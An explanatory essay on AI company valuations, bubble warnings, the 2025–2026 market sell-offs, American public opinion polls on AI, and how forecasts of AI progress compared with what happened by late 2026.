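A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, and distant profits count for less because the money could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services this year. Its revenue doubles every year for n years, during which it makes no profit. After that it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and grows by 4% a year. If investors want a return of r a year, the company's value today, in billions of dollars, is

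V = 10 × 2ⁿ × [0.2 × 1.04 / (r − 0.04)] / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here 10 × 2ⁿ is the revenue when the doubling stops, and the square bracket converts it into the value of all later profits. Dividing by (1 + r)ⁿ gives the value today.

| Years of doubling | Revenue when it stops | Value if investors want 10% a year | Value if they want 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 billion | $115 billion | $96 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | $208 billion | $174 billion |
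| 4 | $160 billion | $379 billion | $313 billion |
| 5 | $320 billion | $689 billion | $564 billion |

Two investors who agree on the company's revenue, growth rate and eventual profit margin can still value it at $115 billion and $689 billion because one expects two years of doubling and the other five. An investor who changes her forecast from five years to four should pay 45% less. One who thinks two years and five years equally likely would pay $402 billion. If she lowers the chance of five years to 40%, she would pay $344 billion, 14% less.

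Share prices can also change a lot without any news about AI. If interest rates rise and investors want an 11% return instead of 10%, the company loses 16% to 18% of its value. If competition halves its profit margin, it loses half its value.

### Extrapolating AI companies' revenue

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. On its IPO website, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. That is a doubling about every 100 days, the same rate that WorldCom's staff wrongly gave for Internet traffic. Anthropic's figure is much better evidence, because a company that sells shares to the public is legally liable for the numbers it publishes.

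Anthropic's 12-fold annual revenue growth is a poor basis for a long forecast. Three more years at that rate would take its revenue to about $117 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy. Growth must therefore slow within three years, but this calculation can't show where revenue will level off. Gary Marcus's example of a baby whose early growth is extrapolated to a trillion pounds has the same limitation.

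One reason to expect slower growth is that some of Anthropic's new revenue probably came at a rival's expense. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). The two companies' combined revenue therefore grew between five- and sixfold, from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion. The combined figure is a better basis for extrapolating demand for AI, since a company can't gain market share forever.

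Many revenue curves rely on a looser measure, the annualised run rate, which extends the revenue of a recent period to a full year. Revenue of $4.2 billion in one month, for example, becomes a run rate of about $50 billion. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. A chart of leaked run rates may therefore mix several methods.

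Run rates can also show a slowdown that quarterly figures miss. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. If it stays there, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though the run rate has stopped growing.

Critics also object that the companies are spending heavily to produce this growth. OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, an adjusted operating margin of −109%, down from $2.50 the quarter before. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reported that Anthropic had lost more than $80 billion during the year and had conceded that its investments might seem "irresponsibly large at first glance".

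Anthropic's share price implies that investors expect much slower growth than the recent 12-fold a year, thinner profits than the worked example assumes, or both. The IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), compared with an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. With the margin and 10% return in the worked example, this price corresponds to revenue doubling annually for about three more years. A single further year of 12-fold growth would justify $2.6 trillion. The shares have risen 45% since the IPO, but the company's value of about $2.2 trillion is still below that.

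### The fall after DeepSeek's model, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests and was free to download. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3. According to V3's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the whole cost of a leading model.

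A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value in one day. The loss of almost $600 billion was the largest any company had ever had in a day. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 3%.

The sellers accepted that AI was improving, but a strong model had cost less than they expected, and they feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew the opposite conclusion, citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Whether the paradox applies depends on how much demand responds to price. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, total spending doubles when people use twenty times as much, but halves when they use only five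 times as much.

Nadella and those who agreed with him were right about the rest of 2025. The large cloud companies raised their spending on data centres, and in October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

### Warnings of a bubble in late 2025

By then many investors were calling the boom a bubble, meaning that share prices had risen far above what future profits could justify. Sam Altman had told reporters in August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In November he put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was heading for a little over $20 billion. Suppliers were also financing their customers. Nvidia had announced in September that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. Revenue from such deals is weaker evidence of demand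 because some of the money came from the seller.

Bank of America surveys about 200 fund managers every month. In October 2025, 54% of them said AI shares were in a bubble. In November, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, and for the first time in two decades more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. Yet the managers were holding 3.7% of their funds in cash, an unusually low share, perhaps because a fund that sells too early can lose clients.

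The Bank of England warned in December 2025 of a possible "sharp correction". It compared American share valuations with those before the dotcom crash and called AI companies' valuations "particularly stretched", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Technology shares then rose for much of 2026, and the Nasdaq set a record on 6 October. On 2 December 2026, after two very bad months, the PHLX semiconductor index was still 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025, EconoTimes reported in *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). These gains do not prove the Bank wrong, because it gave no date for a correction, but an investor who sold immediately after the warning could have missed them.

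### Selling software companies, early 2026

In early 2026, investors sold shares because they believed AI was improving quickly. At the end of January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, including one for legal work such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February, Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, fell by about 16%, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by about 20%. Bloomberg put the day's losses across software, financial and related shares at about $285 billion. On 23 February, IBM fell 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM machines. Over the weekend before, investors had also been sharing a scenario by Citrini Research in which AI pushed American unemployment above 10% by 2028.

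Investors can have good reason to sell even if they think fast AI progress is unlikely, so the size of these falls does not mean they were sure AI would destroy the companies. If a mature software company's profits grow by 4% a year and investors want a 10% return, about three-quarters of its value comes from profits more than five years away, since (1.04/1.10)⁵ is 0.76. A 20% chance that AI will wipe out those later profits is then enough to justify a 15% fall today.

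Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called it illogical to think that AI would replace software tools, since AI systems could use the existing ones. His objection is reasonable, although Nvidia sells chips to both AI and software companies. Customers also pay software suppliers for security, reliable records and someone to hold responsible. Most of the investors who sold shares cannot have tested the plug-ins in real work within a few days of their release, so the falls in share prices are better evidence of investors' fears than of what the tools could do.

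The investors also reacted far more strongly than the Americans in Menon and Zhang's experiment, whose policy views did not change when they read that AI would soon replace workers. Shareholders can act on a small probability by selling within minutes, but a worker who sees a 20% chance of losing her occupation has no equally easy response.

### The autumn sell-off of 2026

The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. It was the index's largest one-day drop since April 2025 and left it nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The chip index fell 12%, Nvidia 9% and AMD 17%.

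Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed the selling to politics, financing and doubts that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow the construction of data centres, which many communities oppose because of their demands on power and water. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which made borrowing harder for "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI.

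The neocloud CoreWeave fell 10% that day and had lost at least half its value in a month. The price of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record 1,268 basis points, or $1.27 million a year for every $10 million of debt. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, this price corresponds to a chance of default of about 20% a year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing the risk. Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for data centres out of other profits, each fell only 2.2%, which suggests that investors worried most about companies that depend on borrowing.

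Three weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November gave a similar explanation, linking the swings in share prices to uncertainty about the pace of data-centre construction and about how much AI investment will turn into earnings. It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government.

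The Bank of England also estimated that the largest cloud companies' total exposure had passed $4 trillion. This figure adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The total is what the companies have promised to pay, and they would lose that much only if everything they had bought became worthless.

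Some of November's losses had little to do with AI. Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, despite strong results, during a crisis over Huang's departure, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). AFP's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026) reports that they rose more than 30% in a day when the company reinstated him on 23 November, then fell by about 8% the next day. Long-run demand for computing cannot have changed that much overnight. The chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that it had not fallen so far in two consecutive months since 2008. Nvidia's troubles account for an unknown part of that fall.

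On 4 December, the chip index fell another 6.4%, a day after it had risen above 10,000. This time the main trigger was The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI's run rate had stalled, partly because customers were unimpressed by its new model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia also confirmed a delay to its quarterly accounts because of weaknesses in its financial controls, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 2.4%, but Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was taking customers and that Amazon had just released a well-received model of its own, so OpenAI's stall may be due more to competition than to weak demand for AI.

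AI capabilities kept advancing while the shares fell. METR published its update with the 40-hour time horizon on 20 November, the same day Nvidia's shares fell 3.7%. The Bank of England wrote in its November report that the capabilities of leading AI models "have continued to grow" since July. The sell-off gives no reason to think that the time-horizon trend has broken, just as rising shares in 2025 did not confirm the trend. Delays to data centres could still eventually slow AI progress by limiting the computing power available for training. Falling sales across the industry would be a more serious warning than falling share prices, because they would suggest that better scores were not making AI more useful to customers.

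### The case for a bubble and the case against

Economists have found that investors tend to expect too much of whatever has recently done well. In a 2014 paper, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sets of survey data and found that investors were most optimistic after the market had risen, and that returns after these periods of optimism tended to be poor. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Shleifer later studied analysts' forecasts for American companies from 1981 to 2015. The tenth of shares with the highest forecasts of long-term profit growth returned about 3% on average in the following year, compared with 15% for the tenth with the lowest.

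These errors run the opposite way from exponential growth bias. An analyst's spreadsheet does the compounding correctly, so the mistake is usually in the assumption about how long the growth will last. In the worked example, changing that assumption alone changes the company's valuation sixfold.

The Bank of England still considered share prices high on some measures after the autumn falls, and thought they depended heavily on technology companies earning the AI profits that investors expect. In July it had pointed to uncertainty about the size and timing of productivity gains, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The circular financing strengthens the case for a bubble, because one company's difficulties could reduce the reported revenue of several others.

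The first argument against expecting a crash is that booms often end without one. Greenwood, Shleifer and Yang You examined 40 episodes since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points within two years. In 21 of them, prices then fell by 40% or more within two years. A crash was therefore much more likely than usual after a steep rise, but it happened only about half the time.

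AI companies' revenue is also large and growing, and the price of Anthropic's shares already allows for a sharp slowdown in growth. The Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth, and in July it said that AI could raise productivity in many sectors. In November it found that the autumn's turbulence had spread little between markets.

Some professional investors accept the growth argument about AI and still expect losses. Ted Parkhill, who runs Incline Investment Management, told Reuters there was "no question" that AI would transform the world in the long run, but that this did not make every AI share worth its price. The companies have limited time to show that the revenue will come. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, Forlini reports, and a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion. At that rate the money would last just under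 three years. OpenAI has already had to lower the valuation at which it hopes to raise more.

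## Expectations of AI by late 2026, and what happened

Share prices reflect what investors expect of AI, but finding out what other people expect requires polls. By the autumn of 2026, about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about half said it had moved faster than they expected. Most specialists had also underestimated its progress, at least on tests of mathematics and programming.

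### "Too fast" and "faster than expected"

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Two polls earlier in the year, by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026), found almost the same overall share.

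| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | about 25% | 8% |

The agreement is reassuring because the pollsters recruit people in different ways. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, while members of YouGov's panel sign themselves up. Polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its random panel the same question.

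"Too fast" is a judgement about what ought to happen. Someone can think AI is moving too fast for schools or regulators to keep up without expecting it to have any particular ability by any particular date. A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to the growth argument. In March, interviewers asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of those adults, 51% said faster, 8% said not as fast and 38% said about as fast.

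Six times as many people said they had expected too little of AI as said they had expected too much. This is consistent with people extending a curve in a straight line, but the question is a weak test of that because it relies on memory, and nobody recorded what the respondents had expected beforehand. Some may have had no expectation until a chatbot surprised them.

### Worry about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American surveys, all with random samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the wording mattered a good deal. When Pew offered a middle answer in June, 37% took it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, against 34% who expected more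 good. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release under the same title, published on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is true in the sense that they do not rule it out. But the question didn't measure how likely they think it is, and a person who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be very concerned.

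People also rarely raise the subject themselves, although pollsters who ask about AI and extinction find a great deal of concern. According to Epoch AI, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

### Why worry is not the same as believing the curve

Quinnipiac's March poll makes it possible to compare worry with surprise, because it asked the same people about both.

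| Group | AI is moving faster than expected | Very concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 58% | 49% |
| Republicans | 51% | 28% |
| Women | 56% | 44% |
| Men | 45% | 32% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by 7 points on how AI's pace compared with their expectations, but by 21 points on how much it concerned them. The two answers were still somewhat related, since women were both more surprised and more concerned than men.

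The political gap is also recent. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so that progress alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that using AI every day doesn't make people optimistic about it. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar result from Gallup, that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup called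 this the "Paradox of the Worried West."

The public's level of worry is therefore poor evidence of whether it accepts the growth argument. Campaigners on both sides mistakenly rely on it. One side counts the 73% as believers in its timetable, and the other treats cheerful people as sceptics about the technology.

### What the public expects by 2030

Few polls ask what people expect AI to be able to do, and by when. Those that do suggest that much of the public already expects AI to become very capable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of American adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

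The most detailed comparison is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which asked the public and the company's staff mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary on a forum for AI developers, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could do at the time but disagreed about the next four years.

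| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (among those who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about the labour market. This is plausible, since much of the work at an AI company is programming, which AI does best. But the staff also chose to work there, and many own shares in the company, so experience is not the only difference between them and the public.

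The public's 39% is high compared with expert opinion. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model to estimate American economic growth in 2030. The result was 5.4% for the median member of the public, roughly double the usual rate, and 17.1% for the median employee. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly until 2030. The comparison is rough, because the public answered questions about their jobs and Anthropic's model calculated growth from the answers. It still suggests that economists may be the biggest doubters of a growth explosion, even though they understand compounding.

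### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

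Todd checked two sets of his own predictions, an article from March 2025 and formal forecasts he made that August for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel had put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd was more optimistic than most of them, but his forecasts were still far too low on two tests. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. On a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53% a year early. The results for his other three formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given.

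Todd has reason to favor this conclusion because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to score. Two other reviews provide a check on his.

Epoch AI examined a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened around the start of 2025. The 421 forecasters were mostly people early in their careers who followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good.

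| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

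(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was new, which raised the starting scores on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 72%.)

These forecasters were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so they did not underestimate progress in general. Their FrontierMath forecast was more accurate than Todd's, though they made it more than half a year earlier. They are therefore an exception to the "almost everyone" in Todd's title, as a group of enthusiasts whose optimism was about right. Their enthusiasm probably does not explain their accuracy, because those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

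The second check is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. With 38 questions resolved, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's scores on three well-known tests, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year. These results support Todd's ranking of the groups.

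By the spring of 2026 that ranking had changed, and superforecasters expected faster growth in METR's time horizon than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

AI researchers had not always underestimated progress either. A 2016 survey asked 352 of them to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that their forecasts were "just right" overall. Experts' tendency to underestimate progress may therefore be recent rather than permanent.

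### Why scores on tests jump

Todd says one of his mistakes was not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

His rule works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double. A version that also works for high scores uses the odds of solving a problem, which are the share solved divided by the share unsolved. If the odds double at each step, a score of 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The score gains 2 points in the first step and 17 in the sixth, so a forecast that extends the early gains in a straight line will be much too low by the time scores reach about 50%.

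Scores on FrontierMath followed this pattern almost exactly. They rose from 2% to 40.7% in 2025, which is about five doublings of the odds, and then to 94% by September 2026, which is about four and a half more. Measured this way, progress that looked like a sudden leap was close to a steady trend.

### Do the tests favour the believers?

Most of the forecasts in these reviews are about benchmarks, and there are several reasons to expect people to guess too low on those. Forecasters are usually asked about new tests on which AI still scores badly, so the scores have a lot of room to rise. They forecast the best result so far, which can never fall. AI companies also train their models with particular tests in mind. Some of the AI Digest's forecasters expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, although that was the test they overestimated.

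Open Philanthropy found the clearest evidence of this in an earlier forecasting tournament with money at stake. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of academic publishing and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Whether they seemed too cautious or too excited would therefore have depended on which forecasts a reviewer scored.

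Some measures from outside the laboratory no longer favour the sceptics. The AI Digest forecasters were furthest off on revenue, which they expected to roughly triple in 2025. It grew 4.8-fold, even from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. The superforecasters on the Institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

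On other measures, caution was warranted. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he accepts that it has had little. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated public concern about technology threefold. Naam compared benchmark trends with companies' internal records, found a very large gap, and criticized a projection that Todd had posted.

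The choice of benchmarks therefore makes the underestimation look more general than it was, but forecasters did underestimate AI's abilities and how much customers would pay for it. Their forecasts for the economy as a whole were about right.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2033) did. But many superforecasters thought the victory would mean little, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). They objected that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that so many AI systems take part that one may win by luck.

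These are fair criticisms, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. It also stressed that superforecasters still led the table, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems as level with them. People who doubt a benchmark would be more convincing if they named in advance a test whose result they would accept.

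### How far off the company leaders were

Todd suggests that when the leaders of AI companies say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. He calls their excess optimism small, which is true of the delay but not of the error in the predicted level of capability. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a level reached 12 months late was still three doublings away on the promised date, so the forecast was too high by a factor of eight.

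The rule is also hard to fail, because it would give a two-year prediction six years to come true. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* lists some predictions that can be checked sooner. Elon Musk wrongly predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In early 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that his company, Anthropic, gave the American government an official version of this forecast in March 2025. It described systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

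In December 2026 AI has arguably reached that standard in mathematics, but not in most disciplines. The deadline has a few months to run.

AI 2027, the scenario many readers found unbelievable, has done better. Todd writes that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. In another grading, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated roughly 65% on quantitative measures. Its revenue forecast was too low: it gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

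### The warnings of September 2026

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety reported the resignation and described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

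Hubinger's two statements are consistent only if he expects AI to become much more capable. Many warnings that never mention a doubling time rely on the growth argument in the same way.

Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. Two days later, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity.

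Polls give little evidence that September changed many minds. About the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in late September as in February. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. Pollsters who asked about extinction in September had mostly not asked the same question in August, so they could have missed a rise in that fear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests there was some rise, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Coxon's resignation seems to have had more effect on how much people talked about AI than on what they thought of it.

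The new attention did not turn into demands for a ban either. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured halting the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% favoured slowing it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were hopeful about its effect on science but worried about jobs.

### Are the warnings hype?

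Some critics argue that warnings about AI are a kind of advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which makes investors and customers want it. Gary Marcus made a similar charge against Matt Shumer's essay in February.

The charge of commercial motive fits some speakers better than others. A chief executive who warns of danger while raising money gains from being believed. Coxon gave up his job and accused his former employer of irresponsibility, so commercial motives are a poor explanation of what he said. This does not make him right about extinction. People who join a company founded on concern about AI are more likely than most to believe in the danger, and one resignation adds nothing to the evidence about how fast AI is improving.

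In the same Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were concerned about human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is hard to reconcile with Landymore's reading that Americans are accepting what these leaders tell them. People may worry about AI partly because they distrust the people building it.

Another objection concerns the record of people who warn about AI. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, cites a mistake by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within about five years. Hospitals still employ them, and Hinton has admitted the error. He had assumed that a machine that reads scans well can do a radiologist's job. Bolt is right that this should count against confident forecasts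 about jobs. But it counts much less against forecasts of what AI can do, on which the people accused of hype have recently done better than their critics.

### Mathematics and Dwarkesh Patel

Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast something like this in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

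The results changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast. He had been a prominent advocate of patience, and had written, in a line that Epoch AI quotes, that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the pessimists did. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On 13 November, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

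Patel had known about METR's chart and its doubling times for more than a year without drawing this conclusion. He changed his mind because of a set of results he had not expected so soon. The results also removed a reason for doubt. Todd, for example, had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics that gap turned out to be small.

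It is less clear whether the same will happen in AI research. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can practise mathematics almost without limit, as it can with programming. AI research involves slow experiments and choices about what is worth trying, and in October OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that full automation is decades away, saw the same results in mathematics as Patel. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Days before the debate, Anthropic had announced that one of its mathematicians, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in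 mathematics.

### What a reasonable sceptic can still doubt

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will soon produce systems far beyond any human, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He is sceptical of this view, but he thinks a responsible sceptic has to accept that AI's abilities are growing rapidly, and should not call the models "fancy auto-complete" or claim that progress is about to stop.

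Williams's sceptic disputes the speed and scale of change. AI may speed up AI research by less than enthusiasts expect, superhuman abilities may be uneven, and hospitals and companies may take decades to change, as they did with electricity. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments don't cast doubt on the direction of change, and that none of them is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side could be right, and that governments should take that possibility into account.

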